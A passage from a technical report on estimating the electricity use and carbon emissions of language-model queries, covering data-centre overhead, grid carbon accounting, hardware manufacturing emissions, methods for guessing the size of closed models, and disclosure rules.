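The opposite mistake is to add an overhead that the starting figure already includes. For example, Epoch AI's 1,500 watts per GPU already includes the power used by the rest of the server and the building. A reader who overlooks this because the figure is given per GPU might multiply the resulting 0.295 watt-hours by a PUE, which gives 0.35 watt-hours with a PUE of 1.2 and 0.45 with the industry average of 1.52. Treating the 0.295 watt-hours as chip energy and multiplying by the full 2.44 gives 0.72.

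The PUE can be changed by starting from the server's energy use, before any building overhead. At the DGX server's 1,275 watts per GPU, the running example uses 0.25 watt-hours, which can be multiplied by the site's PUE. Epoch AI's 1,500 watts per GPU implies a PUE of 1.18.

An estimate can also count idle capacity twice. A chip speed derived from token prices already averages over quiet hours, so adding Google's idle share would count those hours again. A speed from a benchmark on a fully loaded server includes no idle time, so adding the idle share is correct in that case.

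### Which PUE to use

Published values of PUE run from 1.05 to 1.56. The table applies some of them to the running example's 0.25 watt-hours of server energy.

| PUE | What it describes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's fleet, 2025 | 0.27 Wh |
| 1.17 | Microsoft's data centres, 2025 fiscal year | 0.29 Wh |
| 1.36 | Industry average in 2026, weighted by capacity | 0.34 Wh |
| 1.45 | Default in the CLEER dashboard | 0.36 Wh |
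| 1.52 | Industry average in 2026, by facility | 0.38 Wh |
| 1.56 | Industry average in 2024, by facility | 0.39 Wh |

Google reports a PUE of 1.09, which is why 1.1 is a common default. LLMCarbon uses 1.1 in its inference test. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives twelve-month values for individual Google campuses, mostly between 1.05 and 1.15. Microsoft reports 1.16 for both the Americas and the Europe, Middle East and Africa region, but 1.28 for Asia Pacific.

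The industry average PUE is higher because the survey weights small old server rooms and huge new campuses equally. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found that weighting each site by its capacity lowers the average from 1.52 to 1.36, and that new facilities with the best cooling and power systems routinely report 1.3 or less. A large AI company is unlikely to run its main models in an average facility, so a PUE between 1.1 and 1.3 is a better guess for a commercial chatbot than 1.52.

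Operators' published figures also have gaps. Haverford College applies Microsoft's regional values to ChatGPT because OpenAI reportedly leases Microsoft data centres. But Microsoft's averages include only sites that it fully owns and that have run for at least twelve months. Microsoft expects PUE to improve as sites fill up, so a newly opened AI data centre may have a higher PUE than the published average. Google reported a quarterly PUE of 1.22 for its site in Mesa, Arizona, which doesn't yet have a full year of data.

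Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 for GB200 data centres applies at peak load. It is useful for working out how much power a site needs, but using it to estimate energy use over a year gives too high a figure.

### From kilowatt-hours to grams

The running example uses 0.000295 kilowatt-hours, and its emissions depend heavily on where that electricity comes from:

| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Running example |
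|---|---|---|
| French grid | 57 | 0.017 g |
| Google's average for 2024, after clean-power purchases | 94 | 0.028 g |
| Google's average for 2024, from the local grids | 345 | 0.10 g |
| Google Cloud's us-central1 region | 394 | 0.12 g |
| Gas turbines at the data centre | 640 | 0.19 g |

The highest figure is eleven times the lowest, while the choice of PUE can change the result by a factor of about 1.5. BLOOM's developers used the French value for its training run, and Epoch AI notes that most countries' electricity is 5 to 10 times as carbon-intensive as France's.

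### Location-based and market-based figures

Google appears twice in the table because there are two accepted ways to calculate a company's carbon intensity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the building. The market-based method subtracts the clean electricity that the company has bought, for instance through contracts with wind and solar farms. Both come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most companies follow in their climate reports.

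A table in the LLMCarbon paper shows how confusing the two can be. Faiz and colleagues list four Google Cloud regions, with the share of carbon-free energy next to the carbon intensity:

| Region, from highest to lowest intensity | Grams per kWh | Carbon-free energy |
|---|---|---|
| us-central1 | 394 | 97% |
| asia-east2 | 360 | 28% |
| us-south1 | 296 | 40% |
| europe-north1 | 127 | 91% |

They write that carbon intensity falls as the carbon-free share rises, yet us-central1 has both the largest carbon-free share and the highest intensity. The two columns are compatible only if the carbon-free share credits Google's clean-power purchases and the intensity describes the local grid. If 97 per cent of the electricity had no emissions and the other 3 per cent came from fossil-fuel plants at 400 to 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average would be 12 to 30 grams, far below the 394 listed.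 A query in us-central1 therefore emits 0.12 grams by the location-based method and less than 0.01 grams by a method that credits the purchases. Deducting 97 per cent from the 394 grams would mix the two methods and count the grid's own clean power twice, because that power already lowers the 394.

Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based method and report 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent for the median prompt, which uses 0.24 watt-hours. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, which matches Google's market-based figure of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The other 0.010 grams comes mainly from manufacturing the machines, so dividing the full 0.03 grams by the energy used gives 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is too high for the electricity. With Google's location-based figure of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for 0.083 grams and the total would be 0.093 grams, about three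 times the published number.

The accounting method also affects trends. Elsworth and colleagues report that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from a drop in market-based intensity from 135 to 94 grams. Location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so by that method emissions would have fallen about 35-fold. Under either method, most of the reduction comes from using less electricity.

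Microsoft's recent figures show how much market-based emissions can change when a company changes what it buys. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that electricity went from 2 per cent of the company's footprint to 13 per cent in a single year. Oladimeji (2026), in *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*, gives a total of 20.29 million tonnes, up 25 per cent, and attributes the increase largely to Microsoft's decision to stop using unbundled renewable energy certificates. These certificates are sold separately from electricity and let a company count some of its consumption as renewable. The figures imply that reported electricity emissions rose about eightfold, from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes, without a comparable rise in the emissions from generating the electricity its data centres used.

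The location-based method has practical advantages for an outsider's estimate because grid statistics are public, the result doesn't depend on contracts that only the provider can see, and two companies that use the same grid get the same emissions factor. Supporters of the market-based method can fairly argue that it rewards companies for financing clean power plants. Readers can learn very little about two providers' models by comparing one's market-based emissions with the other's location-based emissions.

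### Gas turbines at the data centre

Both methods assume that the electricity comes from a grid, which is no longer safe to assume for a new AI data centre in 2026. Ostrovsky explains that AI companies have struggled to get grid connections fast enough and have turned to generating power on site, usually with natural gas. xAI, for example, used turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

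Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of closed models from tests on open ones, assumes by default that electricity comes from on-site gas, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes a PUE of 1.45, which it describes as a US average. Together, these defaults give 928 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour a server uses, compared with about 102 grams using Google's PUE and market-based intensity. These two assumptions alone therefore change an emissions estimate about ninefold. Users can change both defaults, and the pairing is questionable because a site with its own new turbines is probably also a new building, and new buildings tend to have a PUE much lower than 1.45.

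The figure of 640 grams applies to a site that runs entirely on its own turbines, and most data centres don't. Ostrovsky puts the non-renewable share of data centres' energy at about 65 per cent in 2026, up from 60 per cent in 2020, compared with 57 per cent for the US grid. Scaling the US average of 384 grams by the ratio of 65 to 57 gives about 440 grams. That is probably a little high, because the new plants burn gas, which emits less than coal. For a provider whose sites are unknown, around 400 grams is a reasonable value for the United States, with 640 as an upper estimate.

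On-site power also complicates company reports. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol divides emissions into three scopes, which *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) summarises as direct emissions from sources the company owns (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2) and everything else (Scope 3). Emissions from gas that a company burns in its own turbines belong in Scope 1, so a carbon intensity derived from its Scope 2 emissions would leave them out.

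### Emissions from making the hardware

Mining the materials and manufacturing the chips also cause emissions, before a server has answered any queries. An estimate spreads these embodied emissions over the hardware's working life and charges each job for the time it uses. LLMCarbon does this with two formulas:

chip emissions = chip area × emissions per square centimetre

job's share = chip emissions × time used ÷ lifetime

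The V100's processor has an area of 8.15 square centimetres, and Faiz and colleagues use 1.2 kilograms of CO2 per square centimetre for its manufacturing process, so making one emits an estimated 9.78 kilograms. The same formula gives 8.14 × 1.8 = 14.7 kilograms for the H100.

These numbers cover only the processor's silicon, but a finished accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory, a circuit board and a heavy heat sink. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight H100s, or 164 per GPU, which is eleven times LLMCarbon's figure. For the newer B200, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kilograms per board, or 284 per GPU. Both footprints cover the stages from raw materials to the finished board, but not the rest of the server.

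An independent estimate for the H100, 225 kilograms, is higher than the manufacturer's. To reach it, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, add a figure based on the processor's area, one based on the memory's capacity and a constant for everything else.

| Kilograms of CO2-equivalent per GPU | Memory | Processor and other chips | Everything else | Total |
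|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faiz and colleagues, H100 | not counted | 14.7 | not counted | 14.7 |
| NVIDIA, H100 | 68 | 42 | 54 | 164 |
| Morand and colleagues, H100 | 176 | 16 | 33 | 225 |
| NVIDIA, B200 | 140 | 80 | 63 | 284 |

The whole difference between the two full H100 estimates comes from memory. Morand and colleagues use a factor equivalent to 1.84 kilograms per gigabyte, so their 176 kilograms corresponds to 96 gigabytes, while the H100s on NVIDIA's board have 80. With 80 gigabytes, their total would be about 197 kilograms, or 20 per cent above the manufacturer's figure instead of 37 per cent. The remaining difference comes from the factor, as NVIDIA's data imply 0.85 kilograms per gigabyte for the H100's memory. *EcoServe* (2025) uses only 0.24 to 0.28 for similar types of memory. Estimates of memory's footprint per gigabyte therefore differ more than sevenfold, and memory is the largest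 part of a modern accelerator's total.

Morand and colleagues also compare their results with a study for ADEME, the French environment agency. For the A100, the two estimates are almost identical, at 123 and 126 kilograms. But Morand and colleagues took their constant for everything else from that study's analysis of the A100, which partly explains the match. For other cards, the estimates differ by up to a third.

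The LLMCarbon paper validates its estimate of embodied emissions against the figure Meta published for training its XLM model. The run used 512 V100s in 64 servers for 20.4 days, which is 1.12 per cent of a five-year life. Faiz and colleagues predict 0.64 tonnes, against Meta's 0.66. The close agreement doesn't test the GPU figure, because the GPUs contribute only 0.056 tonnes of the prediction, while the servers' solid-state drives contribute 0.41. If each V100 had embodied emissions of 100 kilograms, which is between Morand and colleagues' figures for the older P100 and the newer A100, the prediction would rise to about 1.2 tonnes.

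### What manufacture adds to a query

The running example occupies an H100 for about one second. Spreading NVIDIA's 164 kilograms over five years gives 0.001 grams for that second. According to *EcoServe*, the host accounts for more than half of an AI server's embodied emissions, so counting the whole server at least doubles the figure. Hardware also doesn't work all the time. Faiz and colleagues cite an average utilisation of 60 per cent in Meta's data centres but don't apply it. Leaving it out means that 40 per cent of the hardware's emissions aren't assigned to any job. With both corrections, manufacture adds about 0.0035 grams to the query.

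Google's 0.010 grams per prompt is about three times as high, although its accelerators use about the same energy per prompt as the GPU in the running example. Elsworth and colleagues take their hardware emissions from an earlier Google study, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, which puts five TPU models at 386 to 1,101 kilograms each. Those figures should exceed NVIDIA's because they include a share of the host machine, plus transport and recycling. Google's 0.010 grams also includes a small amount of Scope 1 emissions.

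How much manufacturing emissions matter depends mostly on the carbon intensity of the electricity. The 0.0035 grams from manufacturing is 3 per cent of the query's electricity emissions at 394 grams per kilowatt-hour and 21 per cent on the French grid. Epoch AI reports that hardware accounted for about 11.2 tonnes of BLOOM's training emissions and electricity for 24.7. At 394 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have emitted about 171 tonnes, and the hardware's share would have been small. Faiz and colleagues calculate that embodied emissions make up 92 to 95 per cent of a model's lifetime footprint in a Meta data centre that gets 97 per cent of its energy from renewable sources.

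Some sources give embodied emissions per operation, which can be multiplied directly by a FLOP count. NVIDIA gives 0.66 grams per exaflop (10^18 operations) for the H100 board and 0.50 for the B200 board. Dividing each board's footprint by its rate gives the number of operations NVIDIA expects over the board's life. For both boards, this equals four years of continuous work at a peak speed that requires half of the numbers to be zeros. For the running example, 0.66 grams per exaflop gives 0.00007 grams, a sixteenth of the result from chip time alone, because a chip serving a language model achieves only a small fraction of that peak speed.

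## Choosing inputs for commercial models whose details are not published

The company that runs a commercial model can read almost every input to the calculation from its own records. An outsider sees the reply, its price and how long it took, plus a record of the tokens if the request was sent through the provider's programming interface (API).

| Input | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | Nothing for most commercial models |
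| Chip type | News of purchases and cloud contracts, but not which chip answered a request |
| Numerical precision | Nothing |
| Batch size | Nothing |
| Routing between models | The model that the user requested, which may not have done all the work |
| Caching | Separate token counts in API records, nothing in a chat app |
| Hidden tokens | Usually a total in API records, nothing in a chat app |
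| Location | Sometimes a region that a business customer has chosen |

API records are the best evidence on this list, but they can be incomplete. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examined ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, almost a billion tokens. The agent sometimes handed a subtask to a subagent, a second copy of the assistant with its own context. The main log then recorded only the subagent's last model call, so 106 subtasks appeared to use 6.0 million tokens when they had used 59.8 million. The log also didn't name the model for 82 of them, and most of the calls had gone to Haiku 4.5, a small model. Correcting both errors raised the estimated energy of the whole workload by only 5 per cent, because the smaller model's lower energy use offset much of the effect of the missing tokens. Subagents running on a large model would not provide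 this offset.

Numerical precision is even harder to determine. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research in which statistical tests on a model's text failed about half the time to detect that a host had reduced the model's precision. It also cites a check of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 of which gave replies that didn't match those from Meta's own weights. Those models are open, so a reference copy exists for comparison, but there is none for closed models.

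### What the providers publish

Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, according to the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* reports that Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro confirms a mixture-of-experts design but gives no parameter count, and that OpenAI has published no energy figure per query for any GPT-5 model.

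Asking companies for data doesn't help much. In 2025 reporters at MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for energy data, and all three refused to share useful numbers, according to Willison, a software developer who summarised the article on his blog. The reporters instead measured Llama models, which used 114 joules per response for the 8-billion-parameter version and 6,706 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The choice of stand-in could change an estimate 59-fold. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misinformation by Omission* that companies have become less transparent about environmental costs as models have grown, and that demand for figures has led people to spread wrong ones.

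### Guessing the number of active parameters

Most guesses start from an open model that performs about as well as the closed one. Eimler and colleagues estimated 100 billion parameters for leading models this way, and put fast models at 30 billion. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) applies the same argument to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and recommends 50 billion for leading models. The argument relies on the weak premise that models with equal performance are equal in size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that the capability developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. A company one such period ahead could match an open model using half as many parameters.

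The share of parameters that are active also has to be guessed. Epoch AI assumed a quarter for GPT-4o and applied it to 400 billion parameters, the top of its range of 100 to 400 billion for the model's total size. Its central guess of about 200 billion would give 50 billion active parameters and halve the running example's energy use to 0.15 watt-hours. Large open models now activate far less than a quarter. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* gives 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 32 billion of a trillion for Kimi K2.6, about 3 per cent in both cases. Trinity Large has the same 400 billion total as the running example and activates 13 billion. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also on the list, has different counts for the two phases, with 8 billion active parameters in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

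The table shows how widely published guesses vary. The last column scales the running example's 0.3 watt-hours in proportion to each guess, with every other assumption unchanged.

| Guess | Model | Active parameters | 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond State-of-the-Art* | Leading closed models | 50 billion | 0.15 Wh |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o | 100 billion | 0.30 Wh |
| Eimler and colleagues | Leading closed models | 100 billion | 0.30 Wh |
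| EcoLogits | GPT-5.4 | 45 to 150 billion | 0.13 to 0.44 Wh |
| EcoLogits | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 to 200 billion | 0.20 to 0.59 Wh |
| EcoLogits | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 to 600 billion | 0.59 to 1.8 Wh |
| Haverford College | ChatGPT | 300 billion | 0.89 Wh |

Scope3, a carbon-accounting company, infers a model's size from its price. For each popular provider, it fits a straight line between the logarithm of a model's price and the logarithm of its parameter count. An unknown model's price then gives one predicted size per provider, and Scope3 averages these predictions, giving more weight to those with smaller standard errors. To be conservative, it bases its estimates on a parameter count from the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average rather than on the average itself.

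A model's price reflects much more than its size. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens in its ordinary mode and $50 in its fast mode, so a regression that assumed size was proportional to price would estimate the same model to be twice as large in fast mode. Such a regression also has to be fitted to open models, but the prices of closed models can include a profit margin that open models' prices don't, because no competitor sells the same closed model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes that even Epoch AI's method, which combines price with speed, has an acknowledged uncertainty of a factor of two or more.

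A newer approach estimates a model's size from what it has memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the number of facts a model can recall, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses how well it can reproduce well-known texts. According to the second paper, a model's answers also depend on its training data, its instructions and the extent of its fine-tuning. A mixture-of-experts model can store a fact in any of its experts, so recall should reflect total size more than active size. If a model has 900 billion parameters in total, the active count could be anywhere from 27 billion, using the 3 per cent active share of recent open models, to the 300 billion that Haverford College assumes.

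### EcoLogits and its energy formula

EcoLogits is the most widely reused attempt to get from these guesses to energy. GenAI Impact, a French non-profit, maintains it as a free software package that reads the token counts of API requests. Rincé and Banse, who wrote it, fitted the energy per output token to benchmarks of open models. In version 0.11.1, GPU energy in watt-hours is

energy = output tokens × GPUs × (1.167 × 10^-6 × e^(−0.01121 × B) × P + 4.053 × 10^-5)

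P is the number of active parameters in billions, and B is the batch size, which the package fixes at 64. The package assumes 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU and sets the number of GPUs to the smallest power of two that can hold the whole model in 16-bit numbers with 20 per cent to spare. It then adds 1.2 kilowatts per eight-GPU server for the other components, divides that among the requests in the batch, and multiplies the total by a PUE.

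In the running example, 400 billion parameters take up 960 gigabytes. That requires 12 GPUs, which the formula rounds up to 16. The GPUs use 0.78 watt-hours for 500 tokens. At 65 tokens per second, the speed Haverford College assumes for GPT-5.5, the rest of the server adds 0.08 watt-hours, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 1.0 watt-hours. That is about three and a half times Epoch AI's figure for the same model and reply.

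The rounding can double the estimated GPU energy, because a model with 266 billion parameters fits on 8 GPUs and one with 267 billion needs 16. Storing the example model in 8-bit numbers would halve the estimate. An outsider who is unsure of the total size or the precision could therefore be off by a factor of two, even with the right active parameter count.

Haverford College's browser extension applies the same method to ChatGPT, assuming 900 billion parameters, of which 300 billion are active. The EcoLogits rule gives 32 GPUs. At the speed above and a PUE of 1.16, a 500-token reply then uses 4.1 watt-hours. But the formula on the extension's methodology page leaves out the power of two, giving 5 GPUs instead of 2^5 = 32, so anyone who reimplements the method from that page would get 0.64 watt-hours, less than a sixth as much.

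The formula does reasonably well for models whose details are known. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits estimates with metered energy in 31 runs of four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The typical measurement was 0.9 times the estimate. For closed models, Rincé and Banse call the inputs "educated guesses". Caroline Jean-Pierre, a co-founder of GenAI Impact, said in *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* (Lucks, 2025) that the team relies partly on leaks and on estimates of what models cost to develop. GenAI Impact publishes the guesses in a spreadsheet, *Supplemental material*, with a warning that the data might not be accurate. Publishing them is a strength because users can replace any value they think is wrong.

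The formula also has no term for input tokens, which hardly matters for a short chat. But for the coding agent that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of the tokens were cache reads. EcoLogits estimated 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks, while the team's own estimator, which extends the July 2026 estimator to cached text, gave 248 kilowatt-hours. Accounting for the cached context explains a factor of 6.7 of the gap, and the other differences between the two estimators explain the remaining factor of 3.7.

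The higher figure is no more trustworthy than the lower one. It equals about 250 watt-hours per million tokens, roughly four times what Hausfather and Couch calculated for similar work, while EcoLogits gives about a sixth of their values. Vartziotis and colleagues took their memory factors from short requests to open models and applied them to contexts hundreds of times longer. They acknowledge that their result is probably towards the high end of the plausible range, and that counting cached reads at the energy an H100 uses to stream its memory would cut it to about a third. The result also depends heavily on the guessed model size. The upper bounds on active parameters are about three times the lower ones, but they raise the total more than fivefold, from 105 to 585 kilowatt-hours, because the fitted factors grow with size.

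### Energy from response speed

Jegham and colleagues estimate energy from reply times instead of parameter counts, but they have to guess the hardware. They sort models into five size classes and assign one to eight GPUs to each. They class any flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic as large and assign it an eight-GPU server. They assume that the GPUs draw 45 to 60 per cent of their maximum power, that the other components draw half of theirs, and that eight users share the total. Each user therefore accounts for roughly 600 to 700 watts for as long as the reply takes.

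Jegham and colleagues assume a batch size of eight, from the middle of the range 4 to 16. They argue that most models produce their first token within a second, and that earlier studies saw such short waits with batches in that range. But the time to first token depends on prefill, and Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Real Cost of Context* that some providers run prefill and decode on separate machines. In that case, a quick first token is weak evidence of how many users share the machines that generate the remaining tokens. EcoLogits assumes a batch size of 64, which would cut the energy per request to an eighth at the same speed and power.

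Jegham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini ran more slowly on OpenAI's own service than on Microsoft's, and more slowly than the larger GPT-4o. They concluded that OpenAI probably served it on older A100 chips, and supported this with significance tests on the energy figures. Those tests show that the two services differ in speed, but not why. Larger batches on newer chips would also slow each user's reply, while lowering the energy it uses. The published result that GPT-4o mini uses slightly more energy than GPT-4o on long prompts therefore depends on a guess about the chips.

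Hidden reasoning further complicates the estimate because it lengthens the response time. For a 300-token reply, the method gives 3.5 watt-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 23.8 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size. The extra time should be counted because the model is computing throughout it, but the energy used again depends on how many users share the server.

The University of Rhode Island group applied the same approach to GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* reports an average of just over 18 watt-hours for a reply of 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4. Some GPT-5 replies reached 40. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily requests, the average would amount to 45 gigawatt-hours a day. According to the article, the group assumed H100 or H200 chips, and the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI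 used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can be four times as fast.

One check is to convert the energy into a FLOP count. At Epoch AI's effective 10.6 picojoules per operation, 18 watt-hours would correspond to 6 × 10^15 operations. That is enough to generate a 1,000-token reply from a model with about 3 trillion active parameters, or 31,000 tokens from one with 100 billion.

Price offers another check on energy estimates. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 at launch, or one cent per 1,000. At $2 an hour, one cent rents an H100 for 18 seconds, and at Epoch AI's figure of 1,050 watts, the H100 uses 5.3 watt-hours in that time. An average of 18 watt-hours per reply would therefore require about 3,500 billed tokens, even if OpenAI spent all the revenue from them on renting GPUs. Some reasoning queries do use that many tokens, so the figure is possible for the replies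 that the group timed. Applying it to 2.5 billion mostly ordinary chat requests is much harder to defend.

### Matching closed models to measured open ones

Sustainable AI Group's CLEER method also starts from observed performance, but takes its energy figures from tests of open models on known hardware. The September 2026 version draws on more than 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens. For each closed model, the method finds the open models with the closest observed performance and uses their measured power curves to estimate the closed model's energy use. The result includes the rest of the server, idle capacity, the building, and the manufacture of the hardware and the data centre.

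Matching a closed model to an open one by speed, and using the open model's measured power, is better than multiplying a specification sheet's power figure by a guessed utilisation, because the measurements come from machines doing similar work. The match is still a judgement. A closed model can run at the same speed as an open one on different chips or with a different batch size, in which case the measured power curve describes a different system. Sustainable AI Group also gives every model on its dashboard the same token workload. This isolates energy per token, as the group intends, but ignores that one model may write five times as many hidden tokens as another to answer the same question.

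Krupp and colleagues describe a similar procedure in more detail. They ran Mistral-Small-2603, an open mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters and 6 billion active, on three arrangements of H100 and H200 chips with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Prompts ranged from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and replies from 500 to 2,000. For each of the fifteen set-ups, they fitted one formula for time and another for energy. To estimate a commercial API's energy use, they time it over the same grid of lengths, pick the local set-up with the most similar timing, and report that set-up's energy as the API's "workload equivalent".

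Krupp and colleagues' procedure finds the local set-up with the closest timing among fifteen candidates, none with a batch larger than 16. If the provider runs 64 requests together on faster chips, a local set-up with a small batch may match the timing well but use several times as much energy per request. The approach has a clear advantage over EcoLogits in that its formulas include terms for prompt length and its square, so they can estimate the energy used by the long inputs that agents send.

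### Why observation can't settle the inputs

The trouble isn't only that each method is rough. The arithmetic energy of a reply depends on the active parameters N and the compute utilisation u only through their ratio:

energy = tokens × 2N × power ÷ (peak FLOP/s × u)

A model with 50 billion active parameters at 5 per cent utilisation takes 2 milliseconds of chip time per token, as does one with 100 billion at 10 per cent or 300 billion at 30 per cent. On sixteen chips, each would produce about 7,900 tokens per second, enough for a hundred users at 79 tokens per second each. All three would use the same energy and cost the provider the same rent, so no one could distinguish them by price, speed or even a meter on the servers.

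That ambiguity distorts an energy estimate only when the parameter count and the FLOPs per joule come from different evidence. Eimler and colleagues pair 100 billion active parameters with about 2 trillion FLOPs per joule, a rate that implies a chip running close to its peak. With these inputs, the running example would use 0.014 watt-hours, a twentieth of Epoch AI's result, although both estimates start from the same model size.

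Two models with the same price and speed can also use very different amounts of energy. Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens would rent an H100 for 12.5 hours at $2 an hour. If the whole price went to chip rental, a 500-token reply would use 6.6 watt-hours. If chip rental were a tenth of the price, the same reply would use 0.66 watt-hours. Price therefore gives a rough upper limit on energy use, which is useful for rejecting extreme claims, but no lower limit.

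Each new observation depends on another unknown. Price depends on the provider's margin, speed depends on how many users share a server, and benchmark scores depend on how well the developer trained the model. Factual recall depends on the total parameter count, not the number of active parameters. Combining these observations narrows the range only if the analyst makes assumptions about the unknowns, usually based on open models.

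Energy use also varies among open models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured 86 of them in 134 serving configurations. Ranking the models by the number of tokens they generated gave the wrong energy order for 18 to 24 per cent of pairs. Among the models that scored above 80 per cent on a mathematics competition test, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. A closed model with a similar score could fall anywhere in that range.

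### Figures from the companies

A figure from the operator could remove much of the uncertainty about these inputs if it came with enough detail for others to reproduce it. An estimator needs to know which model the figure covers, how many tokens the reply had and what the system boundary was.

| Company figure | Model | Tokens | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: 0.34 Wh per average query | Not given | Not given | Not given |
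| Google, August 2025: 0.24 Wh per median prompt | The mix behind the Gemini app | Not given | Given in detail |
| Mistral, July 2025: 1.14 g CO2-equivalent per reply | Mistral Large 2 | 400 | Excludes the user's device |

Altman gave the OpenAI figure in a blog post that compared it with the energy used by an oven and a light bulb. "Average" might mean the arithmetic mean, which a few very long requests can raise a lot, or something closer to a typical query. It isn't clear whether the figure covers reasoning models or image generation.

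The running example comes to 0.3 watt-hours. The journal version of *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Microsoft's throughput-based study, has a median of 0.34 for models above 200 billion parameters, the same as Altman's figure, with the middle half of its results between 0.18 and 0.67. This agreement is weak evidence for any of the three, because a smaller model with longer replies or a larger one with a narrower boundary would fit Altman's figure just as well. At most, his figure makes an estimate of 18 watt-hours for everyday ChatGPT use look very unlikely.

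Mistral released an independently checked life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model. It is the only one of the three that names a model whose size is public. The model has 123 billion parameters and does not use a mixture of experts, so a 400-token reply takes 400 × 2 × 123 billion = 9.8 × 10^13 FLOPs, which happens to be almost the same as the operation count in the running example.

The running example emits about 0.12 grams on a typical US grid, a ninth of Mistral's 1.14 grams. To reach 1.14 grams from 0.3 watt-hours, the electricity would need a carbon intensity of nearly 3,900 grams per kilowatt-hour, about four times that of the dirtiest fossil-fuel plants. Mistral's service must have used several times more electricity per reply than Epoch AI's assumptions imply, or carried a much larger share of manufacturing emissions, or both. Lightly loaded servers would cause both. Mistral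 published the reply's emissions, water use and mineral use but not its electricity use, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

Lucks reported in August 2025 that Mistral's values fell within the range given by the EcoLogits calculator. For Mistral Large 2, however, the current formula gives at most 0.37 watt-hours per 400-token reply. It puts emissions on the US grid, including hardware manufacture, at about 0.17 grams of CO2 equivalent, a seventh of Mistral's published figure. EcoLogits has changed its benchmark data since the 2025 paper, and this has moved its estimate away from one of the few company figures it could be tested against.

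### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations) and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A company that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources, including the operation count, even though it is the one party that could measure it directly.

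The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties that the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a form for the listed information. For training, the form requires the energy used in megawatt-hours and the method used to determine it. For inference, it requires a benchmarked amount of computation in FLOPs, along with the task and the hardware. It has no field for the energy used by an ordinary query, so an official who wanted that figure would still have to convert operations into watt-hours and would face the utilisation problem again.

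The public doesn't see this documentation. The company has to provide it on request to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which have to protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter list, which includes the number of parameters but not energy use. These rules don't give researchers the inputs for an independent estimate, although the AI Office could use those inputs to check a company's public claims.

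### Reasons for secrecy and what an auditor would need

Providers have a commercial motive for not publishing these details. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* calls secrecy about architecture an understandable way to protect a business, but notes that hiding the parameter count also stops outsiders from checking what a service costs to run. Publishing energy figures would reveal much the same information. Someone who knew that a 500-token reply used 0.3 watt-hours on an H100 could estimate that it took about one second of chip time, which rents for less than a tenth of a cent, and compare that with the price of the reply.

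Security is a narrower reason for withholding details. A list of sites, chip numbers and network layouts could help someone steal a model's weights or disable a data centre, but an annual average of watt-hours per million tokens wouldn't.

An auditor could test a company's figure without publishing any of the sensitive inputs. The auditor would mainly need the metered electricity for all servers assigned to a named model over several weeks, including idle and standby machines, and the number of tokens the model processed in that time. The token counts would have to separate fresh input, cached input, visible output and hidden reasoning, and include the smaller models that route or check requests. Dividing the electricity by the number of tokens gives energy per token without requiring the parameter count, batch size or utilisation.

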